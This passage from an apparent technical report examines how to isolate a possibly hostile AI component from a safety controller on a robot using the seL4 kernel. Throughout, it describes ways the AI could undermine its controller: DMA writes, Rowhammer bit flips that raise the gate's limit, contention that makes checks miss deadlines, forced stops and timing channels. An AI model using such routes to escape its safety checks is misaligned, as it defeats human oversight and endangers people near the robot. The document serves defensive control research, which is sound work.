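Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without involving the processor. AI accelerators normally use it to fetch a model's weights and store its results. The kernel keeps partitions apart by controlling the tables that the processor uses to translate addresses, but DMA bypasses those tables. If the AI component can program the accelerator, it could make the device overwrite the controller's memory or the kernel itself without the processor ever executing a forbidden instruction.

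The 2013 proof assumes that DMA is off. Both the integrity and information-flow theorems depend on this assumption, so integrity's advantage over information flow doesn't help here.

Most systems would use an IOMMU, called an SMMU on Arm, to control the accelerator. This hardware checks the addresses that a device uses, much as the processor's own tables restrict programs. Heiser says that LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, relies on an IOMMU to confine drivers borrowed from Linux. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes address translation for devices into account, so the seL4 proofs don't show that an IOMMU confines an accelerator, though it may do so well in practice. At the seL4 summit in September 2026, researchers from UNSW Sydney still listed a clean model of IOMMU support as work in progress.

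The alternative is to verify the driver and let only the driver control the device. The AI component would submit its jobs to the driver, which would check every address before passing anything on. At the same summit, engineers at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, reported that they had verified an existing Ethernet driver. They also needed a model of the device, which they reconstructed from its datasheet. Another speaker warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. An accelerator is harder still because it runs its own programs, which can compute addresses that the driver never sees.

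A designer can also put the accelerator and the AI component on a separate computer. The proofs then apply to the computer that runs the gate and the controller, as long as the network device between the two machines can't misuse DMA either.

### Coverage in 2026

The proofs apply to particular configurations of the kernel. The table combines the Foundation's list with Proofcraft's announcements from 2026.

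| Configuration (one core) | Functional correctness | Integrity | Information flow | Floating-point support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm with floating point | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
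| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except for a faster path for messages | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters because neural networks usually calculate with floating-point numbers. No configuration combined floating-point support with all three proofs until August 2026, so 64-bit Arm is the natural choice for a robot. Its reference board, NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, has a graphics processor that can run neural networks, but using it with DMA would break the proof's assumptions.

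Floating-point support made the 64-bit Arm proof harder. The processor loads a program's floating-point values into physical registers, where they may remain after the kernel switches to another program. The registers of virtual processors raise the same problem. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in his summit abstract that both cases required new proof techniques.

The configurations for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V (*Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*) also have a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The Foundation lists no such proof for 64-bit Arm, so applying the new information-flow result to a robot still requires trusting the compiler. Only 32-bit Arm has a completed proof that the initial program sets up the partitions and capabilities correctly, though Proofcraft has started the corresponding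 work for 64-bit Arm.

A designer must also put the AI component, the gate and the controller in different scheduling domains. The information-flow theorem holds between these domains but not between arbitrary threads, because the kernel still schedules threads in the same domain by priority.

### Other kernels

INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system for high-security uses, also has a computer-checked proof of information flow. Murray and colleagues call it the closest work to theirs. The proof covers a detailed handwritten model, which a careful informal argument connects to the code. A programming error missing from the model, or a code change that nobody copies into it, could break the isolation without affecting the proof. On seL4, a computer can recheck the whole connection between the security property and the C code after every change. But both kernels restrict how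 devices use DMA, so the more detailed proof doesn't make an AI accelerator easier to accommodate.

A controller's programmer relies on what the reference manual says about each system call. According to Sison, researchers have proved that seL4's code matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the manual. The hardest cases are calls that wait for another program, such as a controller's request to sleep until the gate sends a notification. Any number of unrelated events may happen before the call returns, and a proof has to show that none of them changes anything the controller relies on. The CertiKOS researchers verified a call in their kernel that waits for an input or output device, but apparently no team has yet verified one that waits for another program. Sison's group has nearly finished proofs of this kind for a few seL4 calls. Until those proofs are finished,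 a proof about the controller's own code has to assume how those calls behave.

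## How can shared hardware disturb the controller?

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as their model describes, and the model leaves out timing. An AI component can therefore stay within the permissions the kernel enforces and still disturb the controller through the hardware they share.

An AI component can disturb a safety controller by slowing it down through the hardware they share. Most research on shared hardware is about leaked secrets instead. In a typical side-channel attack, a program times its own memory accesses to work out what another program is doing. A safety controller doesn't collect information about the AI component this way, so such an attack has no receiver. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, contrast side-channel attacks with their own, which aim only to slow the victim down. Random delays can defend against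 a side-channel attack by hiding the secret, but they make it harder for a controller to meet its deadlines.

If we set secrets aside, the AI component's use of shared hardware can still harm the controller in three ways:

- The controller finishes its work after the deadline.
- The controller decides differently because its decision depends on how much time has passed.
- The contents of the controller's memory change.

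### A 10-millisecond deadline

Suppose the controller has 10 milliseconds to check each proposed movement of the arm, and the check takes 4 ms when nothing else is running. The check can run up to 2.5 times slower and still finish in time. If the AI component's memory traffic makes it three times slower, it takes 12 ms. The result is still correct, but it comes 2 ms after the deadline, when the arm may already have moved.

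A delay can also change what the controller computes. Suppose the controller estimates the arm's speed from two position readings that it assumes are 10 ms apart. If the new reading is late and the controller uses the old one twice, the estimated speed is zero while the arm is still moving. Discarding readings older than 20 ms avoids this error, but a longer delay then leaves the controller with no readings. If the controller treats 50 ms without a message from a sensor as a fault and stops the robot, the AI component can force a stop by delaying the sensor's messages, and stopping is safe for an arm on a bench but not for a drone.

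Delays of this kind are measurable on the bus that connects sensors to a computer. *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026) tested two ways of processing sensor data with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. Competing traffic on the bus raised the time from the sensor's signal to the decision by 78% (0.25 ms) with one method and 90% (0.61 ms) with the other. Increases this small would rarely matter with a 10 ms deadline.

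### What the two components share

Processor time is the easiest shared resource to control, because the kernel decides which program gets it, but neglecting it can still have drastic effects. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) ran a neural network 1,000 times a second on one processor core. With four other busy processes on the same core, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving the network real-time priority fixed the problem.

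Interference through caches is harder to prevent. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and processor cores often share the largest one. Programs on different cores can push each other's data out of it. Cache partitioning prevents this by giving each program its own area, but Bechtel and Yun found that programs can still slow each other down. A cache has small internal buffers for unfinished transfers to and from main memory. When one of these buffers fills, the whole cache stops accepting requests from all cores, even for data it already holds.

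In one experiment, a victim program ran on its own core of a Raspberry Pi 3 while memory-intensive programs ran on the other three. A synthetic victim ran up to 346 times slower. Partitioning the cache cut the victim's miss rate from 20% to 0.3%, but the slowdown was about the same. Seven of eight more realistic benchmarks performed worse with partitioning than without it.

The worst slowdowns occurred on simple processors, which researchers had expected to be less vulnerable than complex ones. Realistic benchmarks ran at most 8 times slower on the more complex processor in an Odroid XU4. Larger slowdowns may be possible on it, because *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) reported slowdowns of up to 56 times in tests on the XU4 and the Raspberry Pi 4.

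The seL4 proofs cover only a single core, where the AI component and the controller never run at the same time. But the AI component can leave the cache full of its own data, which slows the start of the controller's slot. An accelerator can also keep using main memory throughout that slot.

Main memory can deliver only a limited amount of data per second, and the AI component can use up most of this bandwidth without hostile intent. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) studied the DGX Spark, an NVIDIA computer whose processor and graphics processor (GPU) share one memory. They ran tasks such as obstacle mapping and stereo vision on the processor while a language model generated text on the GPU. The tasks ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower. On a server with an H200 GPU, which has its own memory, the tasks didn't slow down.

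The GPU can issue thousands of memory requests at once, and the side with more requests in progress appears to get more of the bandwidth. Language models also keep the GPU sending requests. A model with 8 billion parameters reads about 15 gigabytes to produce one token (roughly a word), whereas none of the robot tasks moves more than 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. Restricting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units barely helped the robot tasks.

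The table applies these slowdowns to the 4 ms check, assuming that it depends on memory as heavily as the measured programs did.

| Platform | Program that slowed down | Slowdown | Time for a 4 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Synthetic, cache-intensive | Up to 346× | 1,384 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Computer vision | Up to 81× | 324 ms |
| Odroid C2 | Computer vision | Up to 32× | 128 ms |
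| Odroid XU4 | Embedded and vision benchmarks | Up to 8× | 32 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Small embedded benchmarks | Up to 5.4× | 22 ms |
| DGX Spark | Robot perception and memory search | 1.7–2.5× | 6.8–10 ms |
| H200 server | The same tasks | None | 4 ms |

The small embedded benchmarks slowed down less because their data mostly fitted in their core's private cache. A small controller's data would mostly fit too, but even a 5.4-fold slowdown is too much for this deadline.

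Components can also compete for the interconnect, the wiring inside the chip that links processors, memory and devices. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes how cameras and USB devices compete with the processors for memory access. Under a realistic sensor load, this contention can cut the rate of one kind of robot-control model from about 30 frames per second to between 6 and 12. In this case the sensors slowed the AI, but they could also slow a controller that uses the same route to memory.

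A controller that runs its own neural network may need the same accelerator as the AI component. Software can't take back work it has already sent to a GPU. On the DGX Spark, producing one token with a large model takes about 70 ms and processing one image takes 285 ms, so a controller with a 10 ms deadline can't wait for either to finish. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) tested a neural network with a 100 ms time limit while other work loaded the processor, memory, disk and Bluetooth radio, but not the GPU. When the network ran on the processor, its outputs didn't deviate, but the slowest 1% of runs took at least 165 ms. When it ran on the GPU, runs stayed below 11 ms. Because the other work didn't use the GPU, this result supports giving the controller its own accelerator rather than sharing one.

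Hardware parts that otherwise have little contact can still affect each other through power and heat. A chip lowers its clock speeds when it gets too hot, so heavy work by the AI component can slow a controller on the same chip. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) deliberately lowered the clocks of a Jetson Thor robot computer and measured the effect on robot AI models. Cutting the GPU's clock to about a quarter of its normal speed slowed the models by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, and lowering the memory clock slowed them by a factor of 3.3 to 4.7. A controller that depended on memory as much as these models would miss its deadline.

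Power saving can also slow a controller that is mostly idle. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, one network took 89 microseconds per run at 1,000 runs a second, but 228 microseconds at 400 runs a second, because the core slowed down under the lighter load. A measurement taken on a busy machine may therefore underestimate how long the controller takes when the machine is less busy.

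### Rowhammer

Unlike contention, Rowhammer can corrupt the controller's memory. Main memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, which it must refresh regularly. Repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that existing physical models don't explain all the major experimental findings, so it would be hard to derive a safe limit from theory.

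Rowhammer lets the AI component flip bits elsewhere in memory by accessing its own memory, which breaks the hardware assumption behind seL4's integrity theorem. For example, the gate in the toy machine forwards numbers up to 3, which is 011 in binary. If the first bit flips, the limit becomes 111, or 7, and the gate forwards everything. Heiser writes in *seL4* that "all bets are off" if hardware misbehaves in this way.

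*From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, although the two measurements used different access patterns. For DDR5, the current type of desktop and server memory, the number is between 5,000 and 12,000. A program can make up to 620,000 such accesses in the 32 ms between refreshes, so there is no natural safety margin.

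DDR5 memory has built-in defences against Rowhammer, but Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found a way round them in *Phoenix*. They caused bit flips in all 15 modules they tested and gained elevated privileges on an ordinary desktop in 109 seconds, according to Antipov (2026) in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes this as the first such attack on a production desktop with DDR5. The Phoenix researchers told The Hacker News in *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that error correction inside the memory chips did not prevent it. All 15 modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident.

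The AI component normally uses a GPU, and graphics memory is vulnerable too. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that defeated error correction on an NVIDIA workstation GPU and gained full control of the host computer. Neither this attack nor Phoenix was tested on the low-power memory in most robot computers, but that memory may still be vulnerable, since Bechtel and Yun cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on mobile devices.

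The most precise defence is to count the accesses to every row. According to *ARTA* (2026), the DDR5 standard added this feature in April 2024. Taneja and Qureshi report that it reduces performance by about 8.4% even when there is no attack. When a count gets too high, the memory sends an alert so that the threatened rows can be refreshed. *Loaded Dice* (2026) explains that each refresh command stalls a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, and one alert can trigger up to four commands. An AI component could cause these stalls on purpose, so the defence replaces a risk of corruption with a risk of delay. This is a good trade for a controller with 6 ms to spare, provided its timing analysis includes the stalls.

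Other defences work in the processor's memory controller. Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 server chip uses one called Sigries. Taneja and Qureshi found a weakness that would make it fail after about one second of attack on average, compared with 13 years for a simpler method based on random sampling, though they had to estimate some settings that Microsoft hasn't published. AMD has made a more cautious refresh mode the default in new firmware for some desktop boards, which may reduce speed. These measures reduce the risk on particular machines, but they don't restore the assumption that the proofs need.

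### Worst-case execution time

The real-time remedies start from the controller's worst-case execution time, which is the longest its code can take to run on given hardware. Heiser (2026), in *MCS Safety*, outlines how a tool calculates it. The tool extracts every path through the compiled program, takes a limit on how often each loop can repeat, and adds a model of how long instructions take, including the effects of caches. It then solves a set of equations to find the slowest path.

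Suppose the check needs 0.4 ms to start and then examines six joints. A joint takes 0.3 ms, or 0.6 ms if it is near its limit. The bound is

0.4 + 6 × 0.6 = 4 ms.

If only one joint can be near its limit at a time, the true worst case is 0.4 + 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 ms. The tool can't use that constraint unless someone supplies it. For the seL4 kernel, Heiser's group proves such constraints about the C code and transfers them to the compiled program. The kernel needs its own worst-case bound because the controller may have to wait for a system call to finish.

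The method depends on an accurate model of the processor. Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, so seL4's original analysis went out of date. Heiser's group has redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors, whose designs they can inspect. The new analysis doesn't cover 64-bit Arm, the configuration whose other proofs best suit a robot. A bound for code running alone also doesn't account for contention from other cores or a GPU. Allowing for the worst contention on a Raspberry Pi 3 could make the bound hundreds of times larger, so a designer has to limit the contention itself.

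### Processor budgets

The MCS version of seL4 limits processor time through scheduling contexts. Each context has a budget C and a period T, and a thread that uses it may run for at most C in every T. A thread without a scheduling context can't run.

In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 ms of processor time every 100 ms, but a network driver must interrupt it often to avoid losing packets. The driver gets a higher priority and a budget of 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can take at most a fifth of the processor. More generally, if higher-priority work has a budget of C in every T, a task that needs time W finishes after about

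W / (1 − C/T).

The control loop therefore finishes in about 25 ms, even if the driver is faulty. The 4 ms check would take 5 ms alongside the same driver. If the driver's share were 60%, the check would take the full 10 ms.

When the AI component and the controller share a service, the kernel counts the service's time against the budget of whichever program called it, so the AI component's requests can't use up the controller's budget. But if the AI component's budget runs out halfway through a request, the service may be unavailable when the controller needs it. The kernel then raises a timeout exception, and a handler can grant emergency time or cancel the request. Heiser would prefer to prevent such timeouts altogether.

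A budget guarantees time on the processor, not the amount of work done in that time. If memory contention stretches a check to 12 ms, a budget of 4 ms isn't enough to complete it. Heiser's group is developing a formal framework for proving that a system's tasks meet their deadlines, and expects to finish it in September 2027.

### Bandwidth reservation

A bandwidth regulator counts the data each core moves to and from memory and pauses any core that exceeds its allowance. Bechtel and Yun extended a Linux regulator called MemGuard to set separate limits for reading and writing. When the attacking cores were limited to writing 100 megabytes per second, the worst slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3 fell from 345 times to 1.34 times. At that slowdown, the 4 ms check would take 5.4 ms.

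Most of the ordinary programs in the tests ran almost as fast under these limits, but a large AI model would not. The highest read limit tested was 1,000 megabytes per second. At that rate, the model that reads 15 gigabytes per token would produce one token every 15 seconds. A machine with faster memory could allow a higher limit, but the model still couldn't use the bandwidth reserved for the controller.

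Regulators also need hardware that counts memory traffic, and the DGX Spark gives software no access to such counters. Zhang and Ma worked around this by dividing the model's work into small pieces and releasing each piece only when the robot's tasks had time to spare. In their tests, every task met the target of missing at most 2% of its deadlines. Pausing the model whenever a robot task was running worked much worse, because the pause took effect only after the model finished its current pass. The worst-affected task missed 85% of its deadlines.

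The scheduler is useful when the AI component behaves well, but it doesn't fit the threat model here. At 100 checks a second, a 2% miss rate allows two late answers every second. The scheduler also relies on modified AI software to hold work back, and a compromised AI component could bypass that software. Something outside the AI component has to enforce the limit, such as a hypervisor that reserves memory bandwidth, as in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

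### A separate processor

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) quotes Rushby's original aim for these kernels, which was to make a shared machine indistinguishable from a set of physically separate ones. Current shared hardware falls short of this in timing, so the safest option is to give the controller its own computer.

A dedicated core is not enough to protect the controller, because the programs that Bechtel and Yun slowed down each had one. The controller also needs its own memory, and preferably its own clock and power supply. Separate memory chips also protect its data from Rowhammer, which disturbs only nearby rows. The duplicated hardware may be too large, heavy or power-hungry for a drone or a small robot.

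Even when the AI component and the controller run on separate computers, they share the link that carries the proposals. If each proposal takes 4 ms to check, the controller can't check three within 10 ms. The controller should therefore read only the latest proposal, at fixed intervals, and let new proposals overwrite old ones.

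## Can timing channels be closed, and can that be proved?

A controller that can't have its own computer has to take turns with the AI component on shared hardware. Processor budgets and memory bandwidth limits can keep the resulting delays short enough for the controller to meet its deadlines. Time protection has the stricter aim of making the controller's timing the same whatever the AI component does.

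Research on this began with secrecy. In 1973, Lampson described the confinement problem of stopping a service from passing its customers' data to the service's owner. He noted that tampering with data produces incorrect results the customer can see, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. To confine a program, an operating system has to control every route out of it, including those by which an AI component could disturb a controller. The 2013 proof in *seL4* dealt with the storage channels. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, point out that this proof "has no concept of time", so it can't support any claim about timing channels.

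### How one program changes another's speed

A processor's instruction set specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Manufacturers use this freedom to add hidden state that speeds up common cases. Caches hold some of this state, and the rest is in structures that store recent address translations, predict which way a program will branch, or fetch data before the program needs it. This state depends on what ran recently, and much of it remains when the kernel switches to another program. Researchers call timing channels that use this state microarchitectural timing channels.

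Suppose the controller's check reads 500 blocks of data, all of which were in the cache when its last slot ended. Reading a block takes 1 nanosecond if it is still there and 100 if the AI component's data has displaced it. If the AI component has displaced k blocks, the reads take

500 + 99k nanoseconds,

which is anything from 0.5 to 50 microseconds. The AI component has used only its own memory, but it has chosen k.

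With a 10 ms deadline, 50 microseconds would rarely matter, and a worst-case analysis that assumes nothing about the cache's initial contents already allows for it. If the AI component has no control over k, the controller's timing measured in tests remains valid when a hostile AI component runs beside it. A non-interference proof can also treat the clock as something the controller observes.

### Partition, flush and pad

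In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) set out the general principle that the operating system must either divide a shared hardware resource between partitions or reset it before another partition uses it. They implemented this in an experimental version of seL4.

The operating system can divide the large outer caches by choosing where in memory to put each partition. An address determines which small group of places in the cache can hold its data. Pages of memory therefore fall into classes, called colours, and pages of different colours never compete for the same place. If a cache has size S, each group has w places and a page has size P, the number of colours is

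S / (wP).

The Arm board that Ge and colleagues used has a 1,024 KB outer cache with 16 places in each group. With 4 KB pages, the cache has 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours, so the AI component and the controller could have eight each. The inner data cache of their Intel processor has only one colour by the same formula, so colouring can't divide it.

The kernel's own code and data also occupy the cache. If both partitions use the same copy of the kernel, the AI component's system calls affect how fast the controller's system calls run. Ge and colleagues found that with only the programs' memory coloured, one program on the Intel machine could still send 395 bits per second to another through its choice of system calls. Giving each partition its own copy of the kernel, in memory of its own colours, cut the leak from 0.79 to 0.0006 bits per signal.

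The inner caches, address translations and branch predictors belong to one core, and the kernel flushes them (resets them to a fixed state) at every switch between partitions. In the example, k is then always 500 and the reads always take 50 microseconds. The controller runs more slowly than it would with its data still in the cache, but the AI component no longer affects its speed.

However, flushing takes longer when the cache holds more modified data, because the processor must first write that data back to memory. The AI component could therefore delay the controller's start by modifying more data. To prevent this, the kernel pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time after the end of the slot before starting the next partition. The fixed time must cover the longest possible flush and any system call or interrupt that the kernel was handling when the slot ended.

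When the AI component's slot ends, the kernel carries out these steps:

1. It disables the AI component's interrupts.
2. It switches to the controller's copy of the kernel and enables the controller's interrupts.
3. It flushes the state on the core.
4. It reads the small amount of data that all copies of the kernel share, so that this data is in the cache.
5. It waits until the fixed time and starts the controller.

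Assigning interrupts to partitions suits a controller better than the 2013 proof's ban on all device interrupts. During the controller's time slot, a sensor can interrupt it, but the AI component's devices can't.

### What the measurements found

Ge and colleagues tested a desktop Intel Core i7 and a board with an Arm Cortex-A9. For each kind of hidden state, one program signalled by changing the state and another measured its own speed. They estimated how much information each signal carried, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). The true value is zero exactly when the signals do not affect the distribution of the second program's timings, so the experiment also tests for interference.

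Random variation makes the estimate positive even when there is no leak. To measure this effect, they shuffled the measurements 100 times to break any link between signals and timings, then calculated a noise limit from the results. Only an estimate above that limit counts as evidence of a leak.

| Source of the channel | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected (noise limit) | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected (noise limit) |
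|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Inner instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Predicted branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |
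| Duration of the flush | 8.4 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1,400 | 16.3 (24.6) |

Time protection removed nearly all of the measurable leakage, and the only sizeable leak left was through the Intel processor's second-level cache. But some of the noise limits on Arm are high. A test with a limit of 73.5 millibits could miss a leak of about 30 millibits, which is enough to raise the probability of an event from 40% to 60%. These results are good evidence that the mechanisms work, but they can't establish that the AI component has no effect on the controller.

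The overhead was modest. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with less than 2 for an unprotected one. Most benchmarks ran less than 2% slower on the Intel machine with half of the cache colours, and less than 1% slower on the Arm board. When a hostile program kept filling the caches, one Arm benchmark ran 2% faster with full protection than without it, because the hostile program could no longer displace the benchmark's data.

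Shorter time slots increase the share of time spent switching. The padded switch took 58.8 microseconds on the Intel machine. If a robot ran the AI component, the gate and the controller once each every 10 ms, its three switches would take about 1.8% of the time. Running all three every millisecond would let the controller respond to its sensors sooner, but switching would then take about 18% of the time.

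### Missing instructions

The leak through the Intel second-level cache probably came from the prefetcher, the circuit that fetches data in advance. When Ge and colleagues turned the prefetcher off, the leak fell from 50.5 to 6.4 millibits, still above the noise limit of 4.1. Software could not reset the prefetcher's state.

The Intel processor also had no instruction to flush only the inner caches. The kernel had to displace their contents by reading a large block of data and following a long chain of jumps, which works only if the cache replaces old data in the expected way. The available instruction flushed every level of cache, and switches that used it took 271 microseconds.

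According to Sison, Ge's later tests found that x86 and two Arm platforms all lacked instructions to flush much of the state on the core. In some cases software couldn't turn off the hardware feature involved either, so no operating system could close the channel. None of the platforms had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a set time, although padding in software worked well in the measurements.

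Researchers at ETH Zurich added the missing operation to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, as an instruction called fence.t. It resets all the hidden state on the core and then waits until a chosen time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, report that fence.t increased the size of the circuit by 0.4%, took no longer than flushing the inner data cache, and closed every known channel of this kind on that processor.

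### Treating time as storage

Heiser and colleagues argued that timing channels can be proved closed without predicting how long an instruction will take, which would require details that manufacturers don't publish. The proof needs to establish only which hidden state the duration depends on, and that the AI component can't affect that state while the controller is running.

Let t be the time on the clock when domain u performs action a, and let h(u) be the hidden state that can affect u's speed. The time afterwards is

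t′ = t + f(a, h(u)),

where f is some fixed function that nobody has to know. If a, t and h(u) are the same in two runs, then t′ is the same too. The clock and the hidden state become ordinary stored values, so the unwinding method applies to them.

For example, suppose the AI component modifies a lot of data in one run, and the flush ends 40 microseconds after its slot ends. In another run it modifies little, and the flush ends after 12 microseconds. If the kernel pads the switch to 60 microseconds, the controller starts at the same time in both runs. Every later step in its slot also takes equally long, because the flush leaves the core in the same state. If the padding were only 30 microseconds, the controller would start 10 microseconds later in the first run than in the second, and the proof would fail.

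Heiser and colleagues sketched the full argument in three cases. An ordinary instruction uses only the core's hidden state, which the kernel has flushed, and the running domain's own part of the outer cache. A system call also uses the domain's own copy of the kernel and a little shared data, which the kernel must access the same way every time. A switch between domains takes a fixed time because the kernel pads it.

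The clock and the state on the core can't always be part of the controller's view, because the AI component changes both during its own slot. Buckley and colleagues therefore let the view depend on which domain is running. While the AI component runs, the controller's view of the hidden state is essentially its own part of the outer cache. When the controller runs, its view also includes the clock and everything on the core. They built on *Formalising the prevention of microarchitectural timing channels by operating systems*, in which Sison, Buckley and colleagues gave a computer-checked definition of time protection as a form of nonleakage, the property used in the 2013 seL4 proof.

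### Which addresses can the kernel touch?

The kernel's own memory accesses are harder to handle. Nobody can predict exactly which accesses a system call will make, or in what order, because compilers and processors rearrange them. The 2013 proof's solution was to remove every observable choice from the specification, but that isn't possible here because manufacturers deliberately leave the hardware's behaviour unspecified.

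Buckley and colleagues replaced the exact sequence with a set of touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might access on behalf of the running domain. The set may be larger than necessary. For instance, it can include a whole kernel object when a system call reads only one field. This is harmless as long as everything in the set belongs to the running domain. Their theorem then covers every possible sequence of accesses within the set, including the one the hardware performs.

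The theorem assumes that the hardware makes this choice based only on hidden state in the running domain's view. Otherwise a processor could reorder the controller's accesses according to what is in the AI component's part of the cache.

This condition belongs to a new contract between hardware and software, in which the manufacturer has to guarantee more than the results of instructions:

- An instruction resets all the state on the core. Its duration depends only on that state and has a known maximum.
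- Software can divide the outer caches, and the time to access an address there depends only on addresses that compete for the same space.
- Software can wait until a set time after the interrupt that ends a slot.

Buckley and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that a kernel is free of timing channels through the modelled hardware if it meets three requirements. It must satisfy a slightly stronger version of seL4's information-flow property, access only permitted addresses, and carry out the switch correctly. They had not yet proved that seL4 meets these requirements.

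The work still exposed an error in the earlier design. In Ge and colleagues' design, the kernel read its shared data at each switch to put the cache into a known state (step 4 above). Buckley and colleagues found that no series of ordinary memory accesses can guarantee this without detailed knowledge of how the cache replaces old data. They concluded that the kernel could avoid the problem by sharing only the data it needs to choose the next partition, which it always reads in the same order.

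In another test, on a CVA6 processor with fence.t, a revised kernel leaked 9.6 millibits through its code when two partitions shared a copy of the kernel. With separate copies, the leak was 0.1 millibits, the same as the noise limit.

### Progress by 2026

The Time Protection project, led by the Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW Sydney, stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025, according to its project page, *Time Protection*. The original plan was to record in seL4's specification the addresses the kernel touched as it ran. But many existing proofs rely on memory reads changing nothing, and under this plan every read could change the record. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 proofs still broken after the group had repaired others.

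The new plan gives each domain a fixed set of permitted addresses. The group then has to prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside the set for the running domain. In June, Sison (2026) reported in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that this proof was in progress for the specification and that the C code would come next.

| Part of the work | Status in mid-2026 |
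|---|---|
| Definition of time protection | Complete |
| Theorem for any kernel that meets the requirements | Proved |
| Proof that seL4's specification meets them | In progress |
| Extension to seL4's C code | Next |
| Verification of the fence.t circuit | Planned, by the company PlanV |
| One-way messages with time protection | Prototypes built, hardware support in development |
| Proof for one-way messages | Planned |

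These proofs are for 64-bit RISC-V, and the 64-bit Arm configuration that otherwise best suits a robot lacks the fence.t instruction. A RISC-V task group is considering adding it to the standard, which would make it available on more processors.

The RISC-V platform has a new outer cache that software can divide into parts of different sizes. Colouring produces only equal parts in fixed positions, so it can waste a lot of space when a small controller runs beside a large AI component. The kernel can also flush one part of the new cache without flushing the rest.

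### Messages in one direction

The proofs now in progress assume total isolation, with no messages between partitions. A robot with an authorised channel needs a policy that allows messages in one direction but no influence in the other, which Sison calls a data diode policy.

The danger for the robot comes from the controller's orders rather than the AI component's proposals, as it did with the error from a full message queue. Suppose the controller writes its orders to a page that the AI component can only read. The AI component cannot send data back through the page, but it can still affect the controller's timing by reading it. Reading some parts of the page can push others out of the cache, so the controller's next access to those parts takes longer.

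Buckley and colleagues found that seL4's notifications leak information to the sender through timing, even though they carry no stored information back. To deliver a notification, the kernel writes to the receiver's memory, and the time this takes depends on the state of the receiver's cache. Padding every send to a fixed duration isn't enough, because the addresses the kernel accesses also depend on the receiver, and those accesses leave traces in the sender's inner cache. Buckley and colleagues expect that seL4 will need a separate kind of notification for messages between domains.

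Sison summarises three methods for handling shared memory that Varun Sethu evaluated in a 2025 thesis. Copying each message between private areas of memory is slow, reserving some cache colours for the shared page wastes space, and reading other data to displace the page from the cache still leaks information. The group is therefore using the new RISC-V cache, which can flush the shared part on its own, and is padding the flush time so that it doesn't become another channel.

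The policy also has to become more precise. In the earlier seL4 proofs, permission to influence another domain was all or nothing. Under such a rule, allowing the AI component to send proposals to the gate would also allow it to affect the gate's speed through every cache they share. The definition by Sison and colleagues can permit influence through a particular piece of memory and forbid it through the hidden state. But even with a perfect data diode, the AI component could still signal by varying when it sends a permitted message.

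### Cores that run at the same time

Flushing works only when partitions take turns. Some processors use hyperthreading to run two programs on one core at once. Heiser and colleagues conclude that different domains must never share a core this way. Programs on separate cores can have separate colours in the outer cache, but they still compete for bandwidth on the connections to memory. As of 2019, no mainstream processor could divide that bandwidth strictly enough to close the channel. The current proofs assume a single core.

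One way round this is to have all cores run the same domain at any given time. If the controller runs for 1 ms in every 10, the AI component has to stop on all cores for that millisecond, so it loses a tenth of its processor time even if the controller uses only one core. The AI component's graphics processor would also have to be idle during that millisecond, because it uses the same memory.

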